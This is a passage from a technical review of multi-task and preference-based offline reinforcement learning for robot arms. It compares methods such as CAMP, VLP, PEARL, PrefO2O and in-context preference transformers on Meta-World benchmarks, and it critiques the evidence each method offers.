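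One way to limit the damage is to borrow only steps that look useful for the target task. For example, a learner could keep a borrowed step if its pessimistic Q-value on the drawer task is at least as high as those of the better drawer recordings. Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Conservative Data Sharing, in 2021. In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that it works well when there is plenty of closely related data, but that it needs a separate model for each target task and does worse when the other tasks' data are scarce or a poor match.

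In their own experiments on mixed-quality Meta-World data, the method succeeded in 50.7 per cent of episodes with five tasks and 32.9 per cent with 30, compared with 61.1 and 43.3 per cent for a multi-task version of implicit Q-learning. With 30 tasks it did slightly worse than plain copying, which succeeded in 34.5 per cent. Since Meta-World tasks have different objects, these results are weak evidence about sharing between tasks in the same scene.

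A simpler option is to give every borrowed step a reward of zero, which requires no reward formula for the target task. These labels are correct if the drawer reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, and no button recording opens the drawer. The borrowed recordings still show how the arm moves, and value estimates can propagate back through them from the drawer recordings.

Labelling borrowed recordings with zero reward causes errors when they contain successes. If the data include nine borrowed steps with the drawer open for every such step from the drawer task, a network that fits the average will learn a reward of 0.1 for an open drawer instead of 1. This makes the learner too cautious. The error is worse if the drawer task gives $-1$ for every step until the drawer is open, because zero is then the highest reward available and training will push the policy toward the borrowed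 behaviour. The filler reward should therefore be the lowest the task allows, here $-1$.

### How well do reward-trained policies do on Meta-World?

The DaCe-DT method of Wang and colleagues has the strongest recent result on all 50 tasks, a success rate of 88.4 per cent. The recordings came from a separate online learner for each task. The near-optimal dataset covers each learner's whole training, from random movement to convergence, and the sub-optimal dataset covers only the first half. Every recorded step has a true reward, so the larger dataset contains at least 50 million reward labels. Goals vary at random between test episodes, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

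| Method | Uses rewards? | Near-optimal data | Sub-optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task copying | No | 60.4% | 34.5% |
| Multi-task implicit Q-learning | Yes | 56.2% | 43.3% |
| MTDiff, a diffusion model | Yes | 61.3% | 48.9% |
| Decision transformer with task names | Yes | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Prompt-DT | Yes | 71.6% | 51.4% |
| HarmoDT, best variant | Yes | 78.8% | 57.5% |
| DaCe-DT | Yes | 88.4% | 64.0% |

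Wang and colleagues ran the last three methods themselves and took most of the other figures from earlier work.

Copying, which uses only the recordings and the task names, beats implicit Q-learning on the near-optimal data. On the sub-optimal data, implicit Q-learning scores about nine points higher. Rewards appear to matter more when the recordings contain more failures, as they did in the wrong-reward tests.

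The last three methods give a decision transformer a prompt, a short recorded segment from which it can infer the task. DaCe-DT makes three changes. It learns a different prompt length for each task, picks the prompt from high-return recordings that resemble the current situation, and uses a value function to correct the return that the policy aims for. On 30 tasks with near-optimal data, Prompt-DT succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time. Adding only the learned length raised this to 83.7 per cent, only the matched segments to 85.3 per cent, and only the value function to 82.6 per cent. All three together reached 93.3 per cent. Better examples of the task helped at least as much as better estimates of return, although the choice of examples also relied on returns.

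The amount of data also affects performance. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a language model to generate extra recordings from a written description of each task, then turn the same model into the policy. On 30 tasks with sub-optimal data, their policy succeeded in 69.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 63.4 per cent for HarmoDT. With 10 per cent of the near-optimal data, the success rates were 61.5 and 46.8 per cent, and with 1 per cent they were 38.4 and 22.4 per cent. A comparison of preferences with rewards must therefore give both learners the same recordings.

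### CAMP: comparisons within and between tasks

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, train one policy for several tasks from preferences. Their method, CAMP, uses two kinds of comparison for each target task $i$:

- Within the task, a scripted labeller prefers the recording with the higher return.
- Between tasks, any recording of task $i$ is better than any recording of another task, whatever their quality.

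An encoder turns each segment into a Gaussian distribution over a 16-dimensional space, with mean $\mu$ and variances $\Sigma$. Each task also has a learned target distribution, with mean $\mu_i^*$ and variances $\Sigma_i^*$, that represents the best possible behaviour on that task. This extends the single target vector $z^*$ used by Kang and colleagues.

Two losses arrange the segments around the targets. The first uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

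$$D\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu^+,\Sigma^+)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_i^*,\Sigma_i^*)\right) + \frac{1}{D\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu^-,\Sigma^-)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_i^*,\Sigma_i^*)\right)}$$

Here $+$ marks the preferred segment and $-$ the rejected one. In one dimension with all variances equal to 1, $D$ is half the squared distance between the means. If the preferred segment is 1 away from the target and the rejected one is 2 away, the loss is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Moving the rejected segment to a distance of 4 lowers the loss to $0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625$. The second term keeps falling as the rejected segment moves farther away, and Yu and colleagues found that this could make training unstable.

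Yu and colleagues add a triplet loss, the same margin loss that Kang and colleagues use, on the distances of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ from $\mu_i^*$. This loss stops pushing the rejected segment away once the preferred one is closer by the margin. Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating the targets. When Yu and colleagues updated both at once, the method could settle on a useless solution.

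The policy is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can then produce new data from pure noise. CAMP's model generates short sequences of future states. During training, it sees a recorded segment $\tau_k$ with $k$ rounds of added noise, along with the segment's vector $w$ from the encoder, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,\ (1-b)\,w + b\,\varnothing,\ k)\rVert^2\right]$$

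The switch $b$ is usually 0. When it is 1, a blank $\varnothing$ replaces $w$. The model therefore learns to work both with and without $w$, which lets Yu and colleagues strengthen the effect of $w$ when they generate behaviour.

Another loss term trains a small network to recover $w$ from the diffusion model's output, which discourages the model from ignoring $w$. This term raises a lower bound on the mutual information between $w$ and the noisy segment.

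At test time, the policy repeats these steps:

1. Take the current state and the target for the requested task.
2. Generate the next 20 states by removing noise 200 times.
3. Use another network to work out which action leads from the current state to the next one, and take that action.

### CAMP against reward-trained policies

Yu and colleagues tested CAMP on the ten tasks in Meta-World's MT10 set, using the same kinds of near-optimal and sub-optimal data as above. The baselines received different information, some of which has no counterpart in CAMP.

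| Method | What it was given besides the recordings | Near-optimal data | Sub-optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task copying | Task names | 62.2% | 32.0% |
| Multi-task implicit Q-learning | Task names, true rewards | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| MTDiff | True returns, segments of expert demonstrations | 76.7% | 44.0% |
| Method of Kang and colleagues, better version | Task names, scripted preferences | 15.4% | 14.4% |
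| CAMP | Preferences within and between tasks | 68.9% or 63.9% | 56.2% |

CAMP's average score on the near-optimal data is uncertain. The printed average is 68.9 per cent, but the ten task scores average 63.9. The scores for reaching a point and opening a window are both 32.0 with the same standard deviation, which looks like a copying error. A window score of 82.0 would make the average exactly 68.9, and CAMP scored 81.6 on that task with the sub-optimal data. CAMP beat implicit Q-learning by about three points if 68.9 is correct, but lost by about two if 63.9 is correct. On the sub-optimal data, the two methods were level.

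Results on individual tasks suggest that the type of policy matters a great deal. On pick-and-place with near-optimal data, the two diffusion models, CAMP and MTDiff, succeeded in 70 and 77 per cent of episodes, while copying and implicit Q-learning succeeded in 6 and 3 per cent. CAMP had only preferences and MTDiff had true returns, so the form of the label cannot explain why both did well. On opening a drawer, copying succeeded in 68 per cent of episodes without using labels, compared with 27 per cent for CAMP and 20 per cent for implicit Q-learning.

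Both multi-task versions of Kang and colleagues' method did far worse than copying, and most of their successes came from closing a drawer. Yu and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method on single walking tasks, where their runs averaged 59.2, compared with 79.7 in the published work. These poor results are therefore not evidence against preferences in general, and CAMP's nearly fourfold lead over this baseline is weak evidence of how well preferences work.

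On those nine single-task walking datasets, all of CAMP's comparisons were within one task. CAMP averaged 71.6, compared with 50.4 for copying and 81.6 for implicit Q-learning with true rewards. Within-task comparisons and the diffusion model together closed about two thirds of the gap between copying and the reward-trained policy.

Other tests provide only limited evidence about the labels. Removing the mutual information term lowered the MT10 average only from 68.9 to 67.5, which is within the variation between runs. Yu and colleagues explain that copying already does fairly well on these data, so steering the model towards preferred behaviour may add little. The size of $w$ mattered more. Using a single number worked much worse than using 16, probably because one number would have to both identify the task and describe the quality of the behaviour.

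Training on more tasks also raised CAMP's average success rate, from 0 per cent with three tasks to 4 per cent with five and 51 per cent with ten. Yu and colleagues credit the additional between-task comparisons, but each new task also adds its own recordings. CAMP had learned single walking tasks without any between-task comparisons, so a lack of them cannot be the whole reason it failed on three tasks.

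### VLP: preferences that depend on an instruction

CAMP identifies a task by a learned target, while *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a written instruction. Its model scores each video against the instruction, and the video with the higher score is preferred. The model builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and learns from three kinds of comparison.

| Kind | Videos | Instruction | Label |
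|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-task | Both from the drawer task | "Open the drawer" | The better attempt wins |
| Inter-language | Both from the drawer task | "Press the button" | Tie |
| Inter-video | One from the drawer task, one from the button task | "Open the drawer" | The drawer video wins |

Under the inter-video rule, even random movement in a drawer video beats an expert button press when the instruction is to open the drawer.

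Liu and colleagues ran a scripted policy for each task and recorded expert attempts, attempts that stop after half the stages, and random movement. The intra-task labels follow from these three quality levels, and no person labels any pair. Instead of writing reward formulas, someone had to write a policy for every task and divide each task into stages.

The model learned from 45 Meta-World tasks and then labelled 100 pairs for each of five others. Liu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of these five tasks, so only the labeller covers many tasks. The table compares the model's labels with scripted ones, using averages over the five tasks.

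| Policy learner | Scripted labels | VLP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method with implicit Q-learning | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 78.0% | 83.8% |

The VLP labels agreed with the scripted ones on 97.4 per cent of pairs. On two tasks the labels were identical, and so were the policies' scores. All the improvement therefore comes from the other three tasks, where 13 of 300 labels differed. On the button-pressing task, where seven labels differed, the two-stage method scored 72.6 per cent with the scripted labels and 90.1 per cent with the VLP labels.

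Liu and colleagues suggest that the true reward may describe these three tasks poorly, and that the VLP labels may be closer to the real goal. That is possible, since Meta-World's rewards include partial credit. But with only 100 pairs, a few labels may also sway the reward model regardless of their quality. Repeating the test with other sets of 100 pairs would help separate the two explanations. The results also lack a policy trained directly on the true reward, which would show how much information 100 comparisons leave out.

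In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared reward and preference labels from the same source. They used several existing vision models to score how well an image or video fits a task. They then used these scores as rewards for implicit Q-learning and to generate preference labels for a two-stage method.

| Source of the scores | Scores used as rewards | Scores turned into preferences |
|---|---|---|
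| R3M | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| VIP | 59.4% | 51.9% |
| LIV | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| CLIP | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| VLM-RM, regularisation off | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| VLM-RM, regularisation on | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| **Mean** | **49.4%** | **52.8%** |

Preferences did better with four of the six sources, but R3M accounts for the whole difference in the means. Without R3M, rewards average 51.6 per cent and preferences 51.3. Converting a noisy score into comparisons seems to help with some models and hurt with others.

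VLP's accuracy barely changed when instructions named the wrong colour for an object. On intra-task pairs, it was 97.0 per cent with both correct and incorrect colours. Liu and colleagues interpret this as good generalisation. It may also mean that the model ignores colour, which would be a problem if it had to distinguish a red drawer from a blue one.

### Are preferences more versatile across tasks?

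Yu and colleagues argue that preferences are more versatile than rewards because the same pair of recordings can have opposite labels on different tasks. For example, a drawer recording is preferred to a button recording on the drawer task, but the button recording is preferred on the button task. But rewards change with the task in the same way, since the drawer recording has the higher return on the drawer task and the lower return on the button task.

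The between-task comparisons in CAMP also contain no information beyond the task names. Suppose a dataset has ten tasks with 1,000 recordings each. Each target task then has 9 million pairs that match one of its recordings with one from another task, or 90 million in total. A program can label all of them from the task name attached to each of the 10,000 recordings, and those names contain at most about 33,000 bits in total. The copying and implicit Q-learning baselines received the same names as input.

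Only the within-task comparisons show which attempts are good. They probably contribute little on the near-optimal data, where copying with task names scored 62.2 per cent and CAMP scored 63.9 or 68.9. On the sub-optimal data, CAMP beat copying by 24 points, and implicit Q-learning with true rewards beat copying by 25. Preferences and rewards seem about equally useful as information about quality, although CAMP's lead also includes the effect of its diffusion model. Training that model on between-task comparisons alone would measure the effect directly.

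Between-task labels can also be wrong when tasks share a scene. If the arm knocks the drawer open on its way to the button, CAMP's rule still ranks that recording, for the drawer task, below a drawer attempt in which the arm never touches the handle. A reward formula for the drawer would reward the button recording. The rule therefore discards the information that makes relabelling useful, and it is safest when each task has its own objects.

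A person could correct such labels by comparing recordings from different tasks and judging which one performs the task being labelled better. Each pair needs a new judgement for every task, so the work grows with the number of tasks. At 500 comparisons per task, 50 tasks require 25,000 comparisons. If each clip lasts one to two seconds, that is 14 to 28 hours of footage. This may still be less work than writing and testing 50 reward formulas, especially for tasks whose goals are hard to measure.

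Comparisons between tasks add information when the recordings aren't labelled by task. A model such as VLP could sort some of them. Liu and colleagues found that, on the five tasks left out of its training, VLP ranked the video that matched the instruction higher in 91.7 per cent of pairs of videos from different tasks.

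## Can preference labels from old tasks serve a new one?

Labels from earlier tasks can replace some of the comparisons a new task would otherwise need, provided the tasks are similar. On four Meta-World tasks, policies trained on labels copied from a different task succeeded in 84.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 91.7 per cent for policies trained on labels made for that task.

Researchers have reused labels by pretraining a reward model on many tasks, by matching segments of a new task to labelled segments of an old one, and by giving a transformer labelled examples of the new task as input. These methods need from six to several million old comparisons, and some train the new policy online.

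### Pretraining a reward model

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain a reward model on comparisons from ten Meta-World tasks and adapt it to a new task with a smaller number of new comparisons. They expect tasks to share parts, so that labels for opening windows and drawers help with opening a door. Their method uses model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights $\psi$ that work well after a little more training:

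$$\min_\psi \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_i\left(\psi - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\psi)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the preference loss on old task $i$ and $\alpha$ is a step size. The formula measures the loss after one gradient step on each task.

Suppose the reward is $w$ times the distance a drawer moves outwards, and the old tasks are opening and closing it. One segment pulls the drawer out by 1 unit and another pushes it in by 1, so their returns differ by $2w$. At $w=0$ the model gives each segment a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. One gradient step of size 1 on a single label moves $w$ to 1 if the labeller preferred the pull and to $-1$ if the labeller preferred the push. In both cases, the model then gives the preferred segment a probability of 0.88. So $w=0$ is a useful starting point for both tasks, although its predictions are no better than chance on either.

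Only the pretraining is offline. On the new task, the policy trains in the environment while a labeller answers questions. After each batch of answers, the reward model is reset to its pretrained weights and adapted again to all the answers so far. Continuing from the current weights gave worse policies.

With scripted labels, this method did as well as training on the true reward in five of six new Meta-World tasks. It used a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, an earlier online method, for example 1,250 instead of 25,000 on drawer opening. The saving is large only by the standards of online learning. In tests of the ranked-list method LiRE, an ordinary reward model with no pretraining reached 96.5 per cent on drawer opening from 1,000 comparisons, because it could learn from existing recordings.

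Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *PEARL* that the pretraining itself used 1.5 million labels. It covered ten tasks with 25 variations each, and used 6,000 comparisons per variation. At a saving of 23,750 comparisons per new task, it would take about 63 tasks like drawer opening to save as many labels as the pretraining used. A program produced the pretraining labels from the true rewards, so people didn't have to judge the comparisons, but they did have to write a reward function for every old task. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a program could instead label each task's own policy as preferred to the policies of other tasks, much like CAMP's between-task rule.

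The researchers also tested the method with people. Questions chosen by disagreement between reward models often showed two segments that looked identical, so they let users skip questions and added more random ones. Four users each gave 48 comparisons to train a simulated two-joint arm to reach a point. The pretrained reward model led to a better policy than PEBBLE did for every user, but performance began to fall once fewer than 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

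Pretraining can also hinder a policy. With human labels on door closing, PEBBLE made progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. On a real robot arm, the pretrained method finished closer to the goal than PEBBLE in all four tests, but its average distances still exceeded the researchers' success limits. They were 5.6 and 6.1 centimetres for reaching (limit 2.5) and 5.6 and 18.8 centimetres for pushing a block (limit 5).

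In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapt the policy instead of a reward model. Their method picks the questions with the highest expected information gain and allows for wrong answers. Hejna and Sadigh had expected that adapting the policy directly would take more questions, because fitting a reward is ordinary supervised learning and fitting a policy is harder.

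### Copying labels by matching segments

PEARL uses no labels on the new task and very few on the old one. In the Meta-World tests, the old task has four segments, two from an expert and two from random behaviour, which make six pairs. The method matches these segments to unlabelled segments of the new task and copies the preference labels to them.

A button segment and a drawer segment are hard to compare directly because the numbers that describe their objects mean different things. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this by comparing only distances within each task. Let $x_i$ be the old segments, $y_j$ the new ones, and $T_{ij}$ the share of the matching that links $x_i$ to $y_j$. The best matching solves

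$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left|d(x_i,x_{i'}) - d(y_j,y_{j'})\right|^2 T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

Every segment gets an equal total share. In the main experiments, $d$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the recorded states and actions.

Suppose the two expert button segments are 1 apart, the two random ones are 3 apart, and every expert segment is 5 from every random one. Among four drawer segments, D1 and D2 are 1 apart, D3 and D4 are 3 apart, and all other distances are 5. Matching the expert segments to D1 and D2 reproduces every distance, so the cost is 0, whereas matching them to D3 and D4 gives a cost of 1. The algorithm therefore treats D1 and D2 as the good attempts, even though the calculation doesn't take into account whether the drawer opened.

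It then gives each pair of new segments a weighted sum of old labels:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_i \sum_{i' \neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

A label $z$ is 1 if the second segment is better and 0 if the first is. In the example, each match has a share of 1/4, so the sum is 1/16 for D3 against D1 and 0 for D1 against D3. Rescaling these sums to run from 0 to 1 and rounding them gives labels of 1 and 0, which both mean that D1 is better.

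The matching works here because the expert segments are more alike than the random ones. If D1 and D2 were 2 apart and so were D3 and D4, both matchings would be equally good, and the algorithm could reverse every label between the two groups.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

About a quarter of the copied labels are wrong, so Liu and colleagues changed the reward model as well. Theirs is a modified Preference Transformer that outputs a mean reward $\hat r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each step. The loss is

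$$\text{CE}(\hat r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(\hat r + s\epsilon)\right] + \alpha \max\left(0,\ \eta - h(s)\right)$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy between labels and predicted preferences, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $h(s)$ is the entropy of the reward distribution. The last term stops the model from shrinking the uncertainty to zero, which would otherwise be the easiest way to lower the middle term.

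The noise makes the model less confident, which weakens the effect of a wrong label. If the mean return difference is 2, the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.88, and a wrong label moves the mean rewards 7.4 times as strongly as a correct one. With noise of standard deviation 2 in the return difference, the average probability is 0.77 and the ratio falls to 3.4. In most of the experiments, however, $\lambda$ is only 0.1, and adding the two cross-entropy terms gives a ratio of 6.8. The new model also replaces Preference Transformer's final attention layer with two small networks, which may account for some of the benefit.

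Policies then learned offline with implicit Q-learning. The table averages success rates over two old tasks, pressing a button and closing a tap.

| New task | Copied labels that are correct | Preference Transformer, scripted labels | Preference Transformer, copied labels | Modified model, copied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 87.0% | 89.2% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Close a door | 75.0% | 94.8% | 66.2% | 82.4% |
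| Open a drawer | 76.8% | 96.6% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Sweep into a hole | 69.0% | 86.0% | 74.4% | 77.6% |
| **Mean** | **76.9%** | **91.7%** | **76.5%** | **84.0%** |

A simpler baseline, which copies labels according to the direct similarity between segments of the two tasks, averaged 38.1 per cent. Results varied more between runs with copied labels than with scripted ones. For door closing with labels from the button task, the modified model's standard deviation was 29.5 points.

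The accuracy of the copied labels depends mostly on the new task. It was 87.0 per cent for opening a window with either old task, and 76.6 and 77.0 per cent for opening a drawer. Using eight or 16 old segments instead of four made no clear difference. This suggests the labels transfer a general pattern, such as good attempts being more alike, and little that is specific to buttons or taps. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for more similar tasks, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and one measure of the distance between tasks. They also report that performance declines when the tasks are very different, as with the D4RL walking robots.

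The recordings of the new tasks also help explain the results. They came from PEBBLE runs that had used 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels for the same task, so they probably contain many good attempts. The experiments do not include a policy trained with zero reward, which would show how much the copied labels added. On two tasks from Robomimic, a collection of recordings by human operators, the modified model with copied labels scored 34.8 and 74.4 per cent, while Preference Transformer with scripted labels scored 35.6 and 68.8 per cent.

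### Matching comparisons instead of segments

Raw distances can be misleading when tasks have different objects or robots, and the two-expert pattern is of little use for close comparisons. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a representation before matching. An encoder with a small input layer for each task, followed by shared layers, turns each segment into a vector. The method then represents a comparison by the difference between its two vectors and compresses that difference with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a short code from which it can rebuild its input. Extra loss terms give the codes similar averages and spreads across tasks and ensure that a classifier can still predict the label from them.

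The Gromov-Wasserstein step now matches pairs to pairs. A new pair gets the label with the most matching weight, and two measures of confidence determine how much that label counts. If 90 per cent of the weight comes from old pairs in which the first segment was preferred, the matching confidence is 0.9. The other measure is $e^{-D/\bar D}$, where $D$ is the autoencoder's error on the new pair and $\bar D$ is its average error on old pairs. If the two errors are equal, this measure is 0.37 and the label's total weight is $0.9 \times 0.37 = 0.33$. If the new pair's error is three times the average, the total weight falls to 0.04.

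Swapping the segments in every pair reverses all the difference vectors but leaves the distances between them unchanged. If the codes behave in the same way and the old labels are balanced, distances alone can't determine which orientation is right. Matching the codes directly would avoid this problem, and is possible because both tasks share one space.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels for each old task. In Meta-World, they usually used three old tasks for a new one, which gave 300 labels in total. The policy for the new task learns online, starting from the pretrained encoder and a reward model trained on the same 300 labels. Across five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from another robot-arm simulator and one walking task, it did better than PEARL and the few-shot method. It also matched or beat policies trained online on the true reward. Switching to old tasks from a different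 robot arm lowered performance by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The few-shot method was severely handicapped in this comparison because it received 300 pretraining labels instead of 1.5 million, plus 100 human labels on the new task. Wang and colleagues describe its original budget as roughly ten thousand labels, but the appendix of the few-shot paper gives a far higher figure. They also adapted PEARL to learn online, although it was designed to learn from fixed recordings.

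Pretraining plausibly explains the preference-trained policy's wins over the policy trained on the true reward, which started from scratch. A fairer test would give the reward-trained policy the same pretrained encoder. Without the pretrained reward model, the preference-trained policy learned more slowly at first but later caught up on several tasks. Removing the learned representation hurt performance most consistently, which supports the decision to stop matching raw segments.

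The representation captures fairly general behaviour. Its main preference direction correlates most strongly with how much closer the gripper gets to the object, then with how direct its path is, and weakly with smoothness. These qualities are useful on most arm tasks, but a task that depends on a behaviour that no old task included would still need its own labels. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and moved an object into a container in six of ten, compared with two and one for PEARL.

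### Preferences as a transformer's context

A transformer can also adapt to a new task without any change to its weights. It receives a small dataset from that task, called the context, and chooses actions that suit the task, much as a language model follows examples in a prompt. Earlier methods of this kind used contexts with rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewards with two kinds of preferences. A step preference compares two actions in the same state, and the recording then continues with the preferred action. A trajectory preference compares two whole trajectories.

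They train the transformer $T_\theta(a \mid s, D)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ with context $D$, in three ways. The simplest, the Decision Preference Pretrained Transformer (DP²T), maximises $\log T_\theta(a^* \mid s, D)$, where $a^*$ is the optimal action. It therefore needs optimal actions during pretraining but only preferences afterwards, and it works with both kinds of preference.

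In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO) needs only step preferences. With $a^+$ for the preferred action, $a^-$ for the rejected one and $g$ for the logistic function, it maximises

$$\log g\left(\beta\left[\log T_\theta(a^+ \mid s,D) - \lambda \log T_\theta(a^- \mid s,D)\right]\right)$$

This resembles the *Contrastive Preference Learning* loss for one-step segments. In both losses, a $\lambda$ below 1 discourages the policy from lowering the probability of both actions.

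For continuous actions, the log-probabilities become squared distances from the policy's predicted action, and the loss can push predictions past the preferred action. If the rejected action is 0 and the preferred one is 1, predicting 1 gives a difference in squared distance of $1-0=1$, but predicting 3 gives $9-4=5$ and so a lower loss. Putting extra weight on the distance to the preferred action reduces the overshoot. With a weight of 2 the best prediction is 2, and with a weight of 5 it is 1.25. That may be why larger weights improved results in Meta-World.

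In-Context Reward Generation (ICRG) handles trajectory preferences. It trains a reward model that also reads the context, by maximising

$$\log g\left(\sum_h R_\psi(s_h^+,a_h^+ \mid D) - \sum_h R_\psi(s_h^-,a_h^- \mid D)\right)$$

This model then labels the recordings with rewards, and a second transformer, the policy, learns to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high advantage. On a new task, the reward model labels a recording that has no rewards, and the policy uses the labeled recording as context.

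The pretraining datasets are large. In Meta-World, Dong and colleagues collected 1,000 trajectories of 150 steps for each of 45 tasks with step preferences, or 5,000 trajectory pairs per task. The table compares the labels each method used in Meta-World.

| Method | Labels from old tasks | Labels on the new task | How the new policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot reward model | 1.5 million, scripted | 1,250 for drawer opening | Online |
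| PEARL | 6 | None, apart from those behind the recordings | Offline |
| PrefO2O | 300, human | None | Online |
| ICPO | 6.75 million, scripted | 150 per context trajectory | No further training |
| ICRG | 225,000, scripted | 1 | No further training |

### Preferences against rewards in context

The main baseline is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which receives rewards in its context and learns to copy optimal actions during pretraining. Dong and colleagues compared it with their methods on two problems. In DarkRoom, an agent has to find an unknown goal on a grid of 100 cells within 100 steps, with 80 goals for pretraining and 20 for testing. In the Meta-World problem, a robot arm reaches for a point in space, with 45 points for pretraining and five for testing.

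With step preferences in DarkRoom, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did best overall, but the preference methods matched it when the context came from a skilled policy. ICPO did about as well as DP²T there without using optimal actions. In Meta-World, ICPO consistently did better than both methods that copy optimal actions, including the one that uses rewards.

Dong and colleagues suggest that optimal actions are less informative when actions are continuous. The source of the step labels also matters, because they come from optimal advantages, which already take later consequences into account. In Meta-World, a fully trained policy for each task supplied the advantage estimates. The reward context also contains enough information to locate the goal, because the reward is minus the distance to the goal, and exact distances from four positions that don't lie in one plane determine a point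 in space. If the baseline fell short, the likelier causes are its training method and how well the network used those rewards.

The Meta-World result also provides little evidence about new kinds of task, since every task is the same reaching movement with a different end point. The appendix lists the target position among the arm's observations. If the policy did receive it, a network could reach new points without using the context, and the comparison would mainly measure how well each method learned to reach. Rerunning the test with an empty context would show whether the policy needs the context.

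Trajectory preferences worked less well than step preferences. With trajectory preferences, ICRG consistently outperformed DP²T in Meta-World, and it clearly outperformed the recorded behaviour when the context was of low or medium quality. One comparison provides at most one bit of information, but identifying one of DarkRoom's 100 cells takes about 6.6 bits, so the rest has to come from the recordings. A skilled trajectory helps because it heads for the goal and so shows where the goal is.

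ICRG's training objective also has a weakness. As written, it trains the reward model to rank the same two trajectories that are already labeled better and worse in its context. The model can do this by rewarding any step that resembles the preferred trajectory, without inferring where the goal is. Using one pair as context and ranking a different pair from the same task would remove this shortcut.

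## What do human judgements add to recorded data?

Human judgements let people choose a goal after the data has been recorded, even if nobody has written a reward for it. Agents trained on preferences have learned behaviours that no recording shows in full, including opposite behaviours from the same data. It is less clear that people add anything a formula could not, because many of the goals in these experiments have simple formulas. On real robots, asking people to judge several criteria separately worked much better than asking for one overall preference.

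### New behaviours from old recordings

In the maze experiment by Shin and colleagues, the policy learned to circle anticlockwise from recordings of trips between random places, using preferences supplied by one of the authors. The trips cross the maze in many directions, so each part of the circuit appears somewhere in the data. Once the reward model assigns higher reward to anticlockwise movement, the offline algorithm can select these parts and join them. The reward has to depend on velocity as well as position, because moving through the same spot is right in one direction and wrong in the other. Marking a goal state would not work, since a circuit has no end. The same recordings also produced policies that circle clockwise, stay near the top or trace a Z.

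In another maze, 25 comparisons were enough to train a policy that reaches its goal by a longer route to avoid a forbidden region. The evidence for both mazes consists of drawings of the paths rather than scores.

A third experiment uses a cart that slides along a track and a pole hinged to the cart. The data are 1,000 recordings of random control, each 200 steps long. The scores in the table are the average number of steps on which each behaviour occurs.

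| Behaviour | Random recordings | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The survival instinct cannot explain these gains, because every recording runs for the full 200 steps even if the pole falls. If the researchers used advantage-weighted regression here, as in their main results, a policy trained on zero rewards would only copy the recordings and balance for about 23 steps.

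The two spinning policies show why a learner needs someone to state the goal, since the recordings alone do not indicate which direction to spin. But preferences cannot make up for missing behaviour. If the data contained only expert balancing, a reward model might still learn that people like spinning, but the offline algorithm would have no recorded spinning to learn from.

### The six-person study

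In the six-person study, 15 of the participants' pooled answers, chosen by disagreement, gave a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Fifteen answers drawn at random from the pool gave 122.5, so choosing by disagreement made almost no difference.

Single participants did nearly as well, with 15 random answers from one person giving an average return of 119.8 and a range of 116.3 to 123.2. Zero rewards gave 34.5 on this maze in the wrong-reward audit, so one person's answers closed about 85 per cent of the gap. All six participants also taught the policy to circle the open maze, although the researchers judged this by the shape of the path.

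### Crowdsourced labels in Uni-RLHF

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected human labels on a much larger scale in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare recordings, and gathered 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks. Clips of walking robots lasted four seconds, so watching 2,000 pairs side by side takes at least 2.2 hours.

The workers received written judging rules and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and revised the instructions when they saw common mistakes. On a left-turn driving task, agreement with experts reached 98 per cent.

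They then trained policies with implicit Q-learning on three kinds of reward. The first three rows of the table show average normalised scores with an ordinary reward model, and the last row shows success rates.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
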